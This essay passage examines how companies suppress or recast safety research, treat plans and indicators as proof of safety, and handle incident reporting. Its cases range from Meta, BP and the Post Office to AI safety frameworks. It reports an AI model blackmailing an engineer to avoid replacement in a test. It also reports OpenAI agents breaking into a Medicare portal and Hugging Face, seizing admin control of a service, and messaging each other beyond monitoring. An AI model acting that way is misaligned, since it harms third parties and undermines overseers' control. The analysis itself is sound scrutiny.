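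Google later tightened its publication rules again, mainly for commercial reasons. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, had introduced a six-month embargo on some papers and required several approvals. Former scientists said the company was also reluctant to publish studies that showed weaknesses in its Gemini models compared with rivals, according to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). DeepMind answered that the rules tell researchers early what they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year, according to Berkowitz. An embargo meant to keep an invention from competitors can be reasonable, but it is harder to defend for a study of a product's faults, because people are using the product in the meantime.

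### OpenAI's economists

The disputes at Meta and Google concerned particular studies, while those at OpenAI concerned the purpose of a whole team. In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing unfavourable economic research, such as data on jobs that AI might replace, and that at least two employees had left over this. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarizes the story.

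One of the two was Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher who left in September. In a parting message to colleagues, he described a tension between serious research and the team's role as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish research on "hard subjects", Futurism reported. He argued that people expect OpenAI to take responsibility for outcomes because it is putting AI into the world. A spokesman denied that OpenAI had suppressed research and said it had expanded the work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024.

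Kwon is right that a company should do more than describe a problem, but OpenAI cannot build most of the solutions to widespread job losses, which would include unemployment insurance, retraining and taxation. Governments would need the findings as early as possible to prepare. If researchers have to wait for a solution before they publish a problem, they will wait longest to publish the problems the company is least able to solve.

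OpenAI's organization chart lent some support to Cunningham's complaint. Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, known for his skill in damage control. Economic research had previously belonged to a team led by Miles Brundage, which OpenAI disbanded when he left in October 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Brundage, too, had said that it was hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. The reporting line put economists under an executive responsible for the company's external relations, though it doesn't prove that Lehane suppressed anything.

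The team has published a good deal since the dispute. In April 2026 it released a study of 921 occupations, which cover about 148 million American jobs. The study put 18 percent of these jobs, or roughly 27 million, at "relatively higher risk" in the near term, Morningstar reported. The number is unflattering for a company that sells AI, but OpenAI presented the study as a correction to gloomier forecasts. The study also found that unemployment had risen less among workers in the occupations at highest risk than among those facing the least immediate change. The economists cautioned that their categories "are not job loss forecasts", according to Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026).

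In July, *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) found that 16.8 percent of work-related ChatGPT messages in its sample concerned tasks historically associated with another occupation, and suggested that AI may be broadening people's roles. The figure could also be an early sign of lost work, since a shopkeeper who writes an advertisement with ChatGPT may no longer pay a copywriter. OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”* lists layoffs among the subjects the team studies. In June, OpenAI also opened a programme for outside economists, but the company selects the participants (OpenAI, 2026).

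Outsiders can't tell from this whether Cunningham was right. The published work includes some unwelcome numbers, mostly interpreted optimistically, and optimistic economists might have written it without any pressure. To judge that, outsiders would need to know which studies the team proposed and which it dropped.

### The penalty for knowing

The earlier model of reputational exposure helps explain why a company may prefer ignorance even when research would make its product safer. In the invented example of fraud against non-users, the exposure was p × q × C = 0.5 × 0.05 × 40 = 1.

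Suppose the company studies the fraud and uses the results to halve its probability, p, to 0.25. The study leaves records that make the remaining fraud easier to trace, which raises q to 0.2. Jurors are also angrier at a company that knew, so its loss, C, doubles to 80. The company's exposure is now 0.25 × 0.2 × 80 = 4, four times what it was before the study, even though it has prevented half the harm. On these figures, the study would reduce the company's exposure only if it let the company prevent more than seven-eighths of the fraud.

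The 2026 cases against Meta show that internal research can be very costly. In March, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube had helped harm a young woman who became addicted to social media as a child. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had set a $375 million penalty against Meta for failing to protect children. Meta has appealed the Los Angeles verdict and said it would appeal the other, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The company maintains that no single app can explain teenagers' mental health.

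In May Meta settled a school district's case before trial, which spared its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, from testifying (Claims Journal, 2026). In August, more than a week into the trial of a case brought by state attorneys general, it agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle. About $5 billion of that depends on its competitors accepting similar terms. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). The states had relied heavily on Meta's own research and communications, according to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group.

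But the cases against Meta also concerned its public statements and product design, not just what it knew. Brian Schwalb, the attorney general for Washington, D.C., accused it of claiming that its products were safe when its research had found otherwise, News From The States reported. The settlement forbids further misleading statements about its safety features, according to WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*. The states would have had a much weaker case against a company that had published the research and acted on it. The Los Angeles plaintiff built her case around design features such as endless feeds and autoplay, which anyone can see without internal documents.

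A proper test would compare companies whose products did similar harm but that studied it to different degrees. The social media cases don't allow that comparison. TikTok and Snap settled with the Los Angeles plaintiff for undisclosed sums, and the public knows much less about their internal research than about Meta's. Meta also runs very large platforms, so it might have paid the most however much research it had done.

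Ignorance is also a legal risk, because a negligent company can be liable for dangers it should have discovered. Amy Mushahwar, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments*, expects the verdicts to push social media and AI companies to measure safety. "You should have metrics if you have a safety program," she said. That may be good advice for the company, but individual managers have different incentives, because a manager who commissions a damaging study is more likely to be named in court files than one who never thought of it.

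Meta restricted its researchers after their work had caused it serious trouble. According to a news report quoted by Currier, it imposed the restrictions after Haugen came forward. But the restrictions themselves became a scandal when Sattizahn and others described them, much as General Motors' removal of the word "stall" later counted against the company.

### Making it safer to ask

A legal safe harbour would reduce the liability a company risks by studying the harms of its products. It could bar plaintiffs from using a safety study to prove that a company knew of a danger, as long as the company promptly sent the study to a regulator and acted on it. A 2005 law gives American hospitals similar protection for safety analyses they report to approved organizations, though patients' lawyers can still obtain medical records. But a broad safe harbour would have kept Project Mercury secret, since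 the public learned of it only because plaintiffs could demand documents. Any protection should end when a company hides a study or contradicts it in public.

If all companies must study the harms of their products, none can gain an advantage by staying ignorant. The EU already requires very large online platforms to assess each year whether their services endanger children or users' mental health. But the platforms write these assessments themselves, so a company that avoids awkward questions in its other research can avoid them there too. Drug regulators have more power because they can order a manufacturer to answer a specific safety question after a medicine is on sale.

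Under Meta's August settlement, an independent auditor will have access to staff, systems, raw data and internal documents, and will report to a committee of attorneys general. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) specifies that this access covers "nonprivileged" material. If Meta's lawyers supervise research as closely as Sattizahn described, the company could claim privilege for some of the reports the auditor most needs. The auditor could use the raw data to redo some analyses, but could not recover answers to questions that Meta removed from its surveys.

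The public will see only summaries. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that works on online safety, told Bansal and Hendrix that parents would probably be unable to judge the platforms' safety for themselves. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the settlement also creates a research foundation, and Meta will share data with it from users who consent. This lets researchers outside Meta choose the questions, but teenagers who agree to share their data may differ from those who do not.

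### AI developers that publish damaging findings

Some AI developers publish findings that a company worried only about its image would probably bury. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that in a test built around a fictional company, its model Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. That October OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users, so this was roughly a million people a week.

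These disclosures are strong evidence that companies do not always suppress bad news. The disclosures let outside researchers study the problem and make it hard for developers to deny later that they knew about it. Developers may also benefit, because customers and regulators have more reason to trust a company that reports its own failures.

Companies may influence which findings become public in subtler ways than suppression. When a model blackmails a fictional engineer, there is no victim who can sue, and publishing the result can make the developer look careful and its product powerful. Findings about real users are riskier for a company to publish, and OpenAI released its estimate of suicide-related conversations together with the news that an updated model handled them better. Complaints at DeepMind suggest that findings that favour a competitor are also awkward to publish. Warnings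 can serve a company's interests too. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could automate much white-collar work, a White House adviser accused the company of using fear to win favourable regulation.

Readers can't measure this selection from the published papers, even though some of them are damaging. Developers could help by publicly registering each study of harm before they know its result, as drug companies must do for most clinical trials. They could withhold sensitive details and still state the question, the start date and whether the study was finished. With such a register, an outsider could check whether OpenAI's economists had stopped studying job losses or had studied them and found less to worry about.

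## How plans and indicators come to stand for safety

A company that has studied a danger still has to convince regulators, neighbours and customers that the danger is under control. They can't inspect everything, so the company shows them a document or a number. The pressure cooker company might file a plan to recall its cookers and replace every worn lock within a month, although it has 500 spare locks and no list of owners. It might also put up a sign at the factory gate showing the number of days since a worker last got hurt. The sign may be accurate, and the people who wrote the plan may believe in it. But if managers start to treat the plan and the sign as proof that the cookers are safe, nobody has a reason to order more locks.

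*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that organizations adopt many formal structures because society expects them to, and that they gain legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival by doing so. When the expected structure doesn't suit the work, organizations keep the two separate, which the paper calls decoupling. A decoupled safety department has a budget and holds meetings but doesn't change how the plant is run.

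The legal sociologist Lauren Edelman described a related pattern among American employers in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992). Civil rights law left unclear what employers had to do to comply, so they set up equal-opportunity offices and wrote policies as visible signs that they respected the law. This symbolic compliance may or may not change whom they hire and promote. Edelman later found that judges had begun to accept these offices and policies as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.

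Decoupling and symbolic compliance make it easier to recast a danger as a risk to reputation, because an organization can satisfy its audience without reducing the danger. Both can also happen without any such recasting.

### The oil spill plan for Prince William Sound

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for plans to control disasters that nobody really knows how to control. According to a review by Guillén (2001), Clarke argued that such plans are rhetoric to reassure outsiders. The U.S. Postal Service, for example, had a plan for nuclear war that specified who would replace dead managers, though members of Congress wondered who would be left to write letters. Planners often make a rare disaster look manageable by likening it to a common one, as when electricity companies based their plans for nuclear accidents on their plans for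 storms.

Clarke had studied one such plan closely after the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, on 24 March 1989 and lost nearly 11 million gallons of oil. Alyeska, the company that ran the Alaska pipeline and was owned by seven oil companies, was responsible for the immediate response. It had promised to surround any spill with floating booms, skim off the oil, and burn or disperse the rest. According to the National Wildlife Federation's *Tragedy in Alaska*, these promises became legally binding once the state approved the plan. In 1987 Alyeska added a scenario much like the later accident, a spill of 8.4 million gallons about 30 miles from the port of Valdez. The Exxon Valdez ran aground 25 miles from the port.

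The table compares the plan with the response, using figures from Clarke's *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (1989). The dispersant and salmon hatchery entries come from Alyeska's scenario for a much smaller spill.

| | In the plan | In March 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Booms | At the ship within 5 hours | Lying unloaded from the only barge that could carry them; around the ship after about 35 hours |
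| Chemical dispersant | Aircraft at work within 9 to 17 hours | 4,000 gallons in stock, when the spill needed nearly 500,000 |
| Weather | Light wind, waves under 2 feet | Calm at first, then winds of 70 miles an hour by the third day |
| Salmon hatchery at Sawmill Bay | Protected within 6 hours | Local fishers bought their own booms, some from Japan and Europe |
| Result | 5 percent of the oil left in the environment | Oil on almost 1,100 miles of shoreline after two weeks |

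Alyeska's plan ran to 248 pages, but only two gave details of the large spill. For that spill, Alyeska assumed even lighter winds than for the small one, as well as perfect communication among all the agencies involved. It had also given its full-time spill team other duties in the early 1980s.

Some people in Alaska thought a faster response could have contained the oil during the calm first days. Clarke doubted that any amount of boom would have been enough. If he was right, the plan was a fantasy even with the barge loaded, because the technology for cleaning up a spill of that size did not exist.

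State regulators had insisted, over Alyeska's objections, that it include a large spill in its plan, and then approved what it wrote. The head of Alaska's environmental agency later said that regulators had "placed too much trust in industry". When a Coast Guard vice-admiral heard about the accident, he called it impossible because "we have the perfect system". But the plan may not have deceived the people who approved it. One defense of the approvals, in a document in the Alaska Legislature's files, is that every reviewer knew that even a small spill in ideal conditions would leave oil on the shore. The reviewers may have approved the plan because the rules required one, whether or not they expected it to work.

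Guillén noticed that Clarke wavered over whether fantasy documents do any harm. Clarke wrote in some parts of the book that they leave daily work unchanged, and in others that they make people less vigilant and less willing to learn. Guillén suspected that they add to the danger but wanted better evidence. Alyeska's treatment of its spill team fits his suspicion, although the company may simply have been saving money.

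### BP's injury rates

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower. Flammable liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170. The Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, urged BP to commission an independent review of safety at its five American refineries. BP chose James Baker, a former secretary of state, to lead it.

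The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal safety, which concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions. BP had worked hard on personal safety and greatly reduced its injury rates, but it then used those rates as its main measure of process safety, which gave it "a false sense of confidence".

BP also had more relevant figures, but the panel concluded that the company either did not understand them or did not accept what they implied. Managers combined data from different refineries as reports moved up the company, until senior executives could no longer see how any one refinery was doing. BP's auditors mostly checked whether the required safety systems existed, and did not appear to check whether they worked. They kept finding the same problems, such as overdue equipment inspections. This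 is a fairly pure case of decoupling, since a refinery could pass an audit with a complete set of procedures that nobody followed.

None of this shows that BP chose injury rates to protect its image. A sincere mistake seems more likely, since other companies used injury rates in the same way. The panel had instructions not to assign blame, and it could not establish whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which did investigate the causes, found failings at every level of BP. It called for new safety indicators and for a director with expertise in process safety.

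### Why slips and explosions need separate indicators

Slips and explosions have different causes. A refinery can prevent slips with handrails, better boots and dry floors, but these won't stop a corroded pipe from bursting or fix a broken alarm on a tower.

Minor injuries and major explosions differ in how much a manager can learn by counting them. Suppose a refinery has 100 minor injuries one year and 50 the next. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large drop, so the refinery has probably become safer in that respect, if workers are still reporting their injuries. Now suppose a well-run refinery has a 2 percent chance of a major explosion each year and a badly run one has a 10 percent chance. The well-run refinery has an 82 percent chance of going ten years without an explosion, and the badly run one has a 35 percent chance. Ten years without an explosion are therefore weak evidence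 that a refinery is well run, and one year without an explosion is almost no evidence.

Explosions are rare, so managers who want to judge the risk of one have to count more frequent events that can lead to one, such as small leaks, failed alarms and late inspections. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel recommended tracking both these early signs and accidents. It also warned that people "can forget to be afraid" when years pass without an accident.

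BP had a larger disaster three years later, when the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for it in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded on 20 April 2010 and killed 11 workers. Managers from BP and from Transocean, which owned the rig, were on board that day, partly to celebrate seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work. The injury record was genuine, but it did not cover the pressure in the well.

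BP's spill plan for the Gulf, which a federal regulator had approved, listed walruses, sea otters and sea lions among the wildlife to protect, though none of them live there. Several other oil companies' Gulf plans also listed walruses, which suggests that somebody had copied the text from a plan for colder waters. The error is good evidence that neither BP nor the regulator had read the plan as something they might have to use. Three weeks after the explosion, Grist (2010) interviewed Clarke and reported that he regarded most corporate contingency plans as fantasy documents. That goes further than his book as Guillén described it, which includes several disasters that realistic planning had made less severe.

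### Safetywashing

AI developers publish test scores as evidence that their models are safe. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared dozens of models to see whether popular safety tests measured anything separate from general ability. They found that scores on many of these tests rose with the models' general capabilities and the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore build a more capable model and present its higher score as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing. As with BP's mistake, the improvement is real but may have little to do with the danger.

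A safety test can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capability, since users are better off if more capable models make fewer false statements. The correlation mattered mainly for judging whether safety research had added anything.

Developers now base their most important safety decisions on tests that are less open to this problem. These tests measure whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, so a more capable model gets a more worrying result. But the results are often inconclusive. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take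 so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Since 2023, developers have published safety frameworks that set out what they will do about such results. A framework names dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds, and lists the safeguards the developer must have once a model crosses one. To judge whether a framework controls anything, a reader can ask whether a test result could stop a release, who decides, and whether the company changed the rule when its models got close to the threshold.

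Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023), as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic's own executives decided whether it had kept up.

The policy had some effect. To meet its third safety level, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous material about chemical and biological weapons, and it activated that level's safeguards in May 2025. But earlier that month, shortly before the level's security requirements were due to apply, Anthropic had narrowed them so that they no longer covered theft of the model by certain insiders with sophisticated access.

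On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause. It said that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable states "currently not possible". According to Firstpost, the company also mentioned "heightened competition".

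Anthropic could have kept the promise and defined the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy, and openly dropping a promise does mislead fewer people than quietly making it meaningless. But Anthropic had suspected in 2023 that it could not meet the highest levels alone, and had hoped governments would step in before it reached them. It had also left those levels largely undefined, so its promise was most precise for the models least likely to force a pause.

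Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes a list of "nonbinding but publicly-declared" safety goals and grades its own progress. It must also publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. In some circumstances outside experts must review the report, although this was not required for the models of February 2026. Missing a goal may embarrass Anthropic, but it can still release the model, so its adherence to the goals depends almost entirely on its concern for its reputation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any developer's safety commitments worthless.

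### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's 2023 framework ruled out releasing any model with more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025 the company said it would consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, Fortune (2025) reported. The change was smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI used to rate a model's risk after adding safeguards, whereas it now rates what the model can do and then judges whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI also removed manipulation and persuasion from the framework, leaving them to its terms of service and monitoring. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) described the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks. The company also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

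Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. A model that reaches the highest threshold, "Critical", needs adequate safeguards during development as well as before release.

OpenAI first had to apply that rule in August 2026. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release and put its largest planned training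 run on hold. It also expanded its monitoring, which added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored work.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release with stronger protections. The company limited access to the model's most powerful hacking tools and admitted that this would also block some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

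This is the best evidence so far that a framework can constrain a developer. OpenAI acted before it was sure, accepted delays and costs, and rated Astra as Critical when it could have argued that the model fell just short. But OpenAI alone judged whether the new safeguards were sufficient. In 2025, the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that the framework generally did not specify how certain the company had to be that its safeguards worked. The break-in also makes the pause hard to interpret, because OpenAI might have stopped to secure its systems after such a public failure even without a framework.

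The break-in exposed a gap much like BP's. Axios reported that OpenAI believed the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the break-in. But the model was still in testing, and OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every training and test run in which models used tools. Most of the framework's requirements applied to release, so a model could cause an accident before they took effect. Mowshowitz had objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework covered only specific dangers the company could name and measure.

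OpenAI is rewriting the framework because its models have begun to reach thresholds that mostly date from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new version may close the gap or relax the rules. One way to tell will be whether it still classifies a model like Astra as Critical and requires at least the same safeguards.

### Whether symbolic commitments gain force

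Defenders of weak commitments argue that outsiders can hold a company to them later. Research on Edelman's subject gives this some support. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly followed 708 American workplaces over three decades. Those that made particular people responsible for diversity, through staff positions or committees, went on to employ more women and Black people as managers. Diversity training, which gave nobody that responsibility, did much less. An office that an employer creates for show may therefore start to have an effect if the people in it take the job seriously.

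AI frameworks have gained some force too. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that voluntary frameworks became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union that require developers to publish such frameworks. In May 2026 OpenAI included parts of its own framework in a document describing how it complies with such laws (OpenAI, 2026). A company may find it harder to abandon a promise once a regulator has a copy.

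Outside scrutiny did not stop Anthropic from giving up its promise to pause, which outsiders had read, quoted and relied on for more than two years. Legal force may not be enough either. Alyeska's plan had been legally binding for years before the spill, and the boom was still off the barge. Alaska got a much stronger response system only after the spill, when Congress required escort vessels for tankers in the sound and Alyeska set up a permanent escort and response service.

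A regulator could have found the missing boom with a surprise drill. As Clarke noted, airline pilots and nuclear plant operators practise for emergencies in simulators, so they discover some of the faults in their plans before an accident happens. AI developers could hold drills too. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause a model's activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. An outside auditor could trigger such an alert without warning, during a run that the company badly wants to finish, and time how long the staff take to pause it.

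## How organizations report incidents and limit inquiries

After an accident, people in an organization have to notice the harm, record it, tell those affected, make a public statement and, if the matter is serious, answer to an outside inquiry. They usually have to start before they know exactly what happened. At each stage they may have to choose between protecting people and protecting the organization's standing. The table gives examples for the pressure cooker company after a lid scalds a customer.

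| Stage | Choice that protects people | Choice that protects standing |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Ask repair shops whether they have seen other worn locks | Treat the complaint as a single case |
| Internal record | Write down the fault and who knew about it | File it as a customer dispute |
| Notice to those affected | Tell owners at once to stop using the cooker | Wait for a complete explanation |
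| Public statement | Give the number of cookers that may be faulty | Announce that there is no evidence of a general problem |
| Outside inquiry | Let investigators ask for any file they need | Choose the questions and the files for them |

Some of the choices in the last column have ordinary justifications. If the company warns everyone before it knows which cookers are faulty, it may frighten owners whose cookers are safe.

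### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999 Britain's state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches, and the Post Office made them pay for any shortfall that Horizon showed. It also prosecuted many of them itself, even though it was the supposed victim. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, about 700 of them brought by the Post Office. But Horizon had bugs that could make money appear to be missing when it wasn't.

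A public inquiry chaired by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, obtained the Post Office's internal documents and questioned many of the people who wrote them. Subpostmasters told the inquiry that they had reported unexplained shortfalls to a helpline, where staff assured them that nobody else had the problem. Callers who believed this had no reason to suspect the system or look for others with the same problem.

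In 2010 staff from the Post Office and Fujitsu met to discuss a bug in Horizon that could make a branch's accounts seem to balance when they did not. Besides the accounting errors, they wrote in their notes that news of the bug could make branches lose confidence in Horizon, affect current court cases and give branches "ammunition to blame Horizon for future discrepancies". A description of the bug reached the Post Office's lawyers days before the trial of Seema Misra, a subpostmaster who blamed Horizon for her losses. Her defence never received it. She was pregnant when she went to prison, and the Court of Appeal did not quash her conviction until 2021.

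In August 2010 Rod Ismay, a senior manager, wrote a report on why the Post Office could trust Horizon. He told the inquiry that his boss had asked only for reasons to be confident. Ismay also argued against commissioning an independent review, partly because he correctly foresaw what it could lead to. He wrote that "any investigation would need to be disclosed in court", and that if the Post Office seemed to doubt its own system, it would have to halt its prosecutions and people might ask about those it had already sent to prison.

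### The investigators the Post Office hired

In 2012, under pressure from members of Parliament, the Post Office hired Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants, to examine Horizon. A few days before the firm's interim report came out in July 2013, the Post Office's chief executive, Paula Vennells, asked her husband for a "non-emotive" word for computer bugs. He suggested "exception or anomaly", and she passed this on to colleagues, including the communications director, Mark Davies, who liked "exception". An "anomaly" in a branch's accounts could also be the subpostmaster's mistake, so a defence lawyer who heard that word would be less likely to ask for evidence of a fault in Horizon than one who heard "bug".

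Second Sight reported that it had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems, but also that the Post Office knew of two defects that had affected 76 branches. In public, the Post Office emphasized the first finding. It described that finding accurately, but the investigation was unfinished.

Vennells was also considering whether to review false accounting convictions from the previous five to ten years. Davies warned her by email that announcing such a review would turn the matter into "front page news". She replied, "I will take your steer." At the inquiry she said she did not recall consciously deciding not to review past cases, and the Post Office's outside lawyers did review prosecutions from 2010 onwards. Even so, few organizations leave such a direct record of treating a substantive risk as a reputational one. The chief executive took advice from the head of communications on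 whether to check if innocent people had criminal records, and he answered with a warning about press coverage.

A week after the interim report, a barrister named Simon Clarke advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer, whose evidence had supported many prosecutions, had failed to tell the courts about bugs he knew of. In August, having heard that someone had ordered the destruction of minutes from a weekly call about Horizon's problems, Clarke wrote again to say that the Post Office had a duty to keep such records. That month or soon after, Vennells wrote in a private note that her general counsel, Susan Crichton, who had dealt with Second Sight, had possibly "put her integrity as a lawyer above the interests of the business".

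The Post Office gave Second Sight less access as its questions got harder. The investigators wanted the Post Office's full prosecution files, which would have shown what its lawyers knew when they took people to court. The Post Office refused, and one of the investigators, Ian Henderson, complained to a parliamentary committee in February 2015. At the same hearing, Vennells said the Post Office had found no evidence of miscarriages of justice. In March it ended Second Sight's contract, shortly before the firm's final report. Henderson told the inquiry that by then he believed he was dealing with a cover-up.

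The Post Office kept defending Horizon in court until December 2019, when a High Court judge found that the original version had not been "remotely robust". In the first volume of his final report, published in July 2025, Williams concluded that some senior employees knew, or should have known, that the original system could make errors, but the Post Office still "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

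Protecting its image was only one of the Post Office's motives. It also stood to lose money if subpostmasters stopped paying for shortfalls or sued, and many of its staff seem to have sincerely believed that they were catching thieves. It deserves some credit for hiring Second Sight, which no law required. But an organization that invites investigators in can still decide how much they see, so how it responds when they ask for something damaging matters more than the invitation.

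### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model, working as an agent on a research task, got into an Australian government website without permission. The site publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. According to the government, the agent accessed no personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

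The agent entered the portal on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team searched "billions" of past training and test runs and had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. The agency first heard of the breach 83 days after it happened and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew about it.

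OpenAI wrote fairly frankly in the email that one of its models had made the server carry out instructions and had read internal files, and it offered a briefing and evidence. But it called the matter a "security vulnerability", as an outside researcher would when reporting a fault in somebody else's website. Services Australia handled it that way too. Its staff found the email almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox, then spent the next few days confirming that the vulnerability existed. The agency did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian.

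Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had delayed because it "wanted to understand more of the facts" before it spoke to those affected (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). He added that it had learned to inform people even with partial information. Staff at General Motors gave a similar reason for their delay over the ignition switch defect. It is a poor reason when the people affected need little information to act. Services Australia could have closed the hole without knowing why the agent had broken in, and until it did, anyone else who found the hole could have used it.

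The Australian government was slow as well. The news took nine days after OpenAI's email to reach the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute. The messages also show staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to. They may have been concerned about looking uninformed, but the worry may also have been prudent, since an announcement could have drawn attackers to a portal that technicians were still repairing. The government said it was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing on 22 September, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

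Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, after a call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He said the company had taken "way too long". OpenAI apologized four days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Albanese then called the company constructive and open, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). Altman declined to appear before the parliamentary inquiry. Kwon flew in and opened his testimony with an apology, but took no questions from the reporters outside (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

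### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it was searching its records after a more serious breach in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. According to the technical report it published on 26 August, an internal team saw agents in late May leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to a hacking test. They advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, staff found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. Staff shut the service down, closed the weaknesses they had found and told the supplier. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents entered Hugging Face's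 systems between 11 and 13 July.

OpenAI has published nothing to suggest that anyone was thinking about publicity on 27 June. Staff who test hacking skills expect agents to behave strangely, so the alert may have seemed routine, much as damaged O-rings did at NASA. OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood in early July how significant the messages between agents were. Some AI company employees have described pressure to release products, which could also make people reluctant to stop a test, but OpenAI's report does not cover such pressure.

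Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate, and by 20 July they had evidence that their own agents might be responsible. They told Hugging Face that day and the public the day after.

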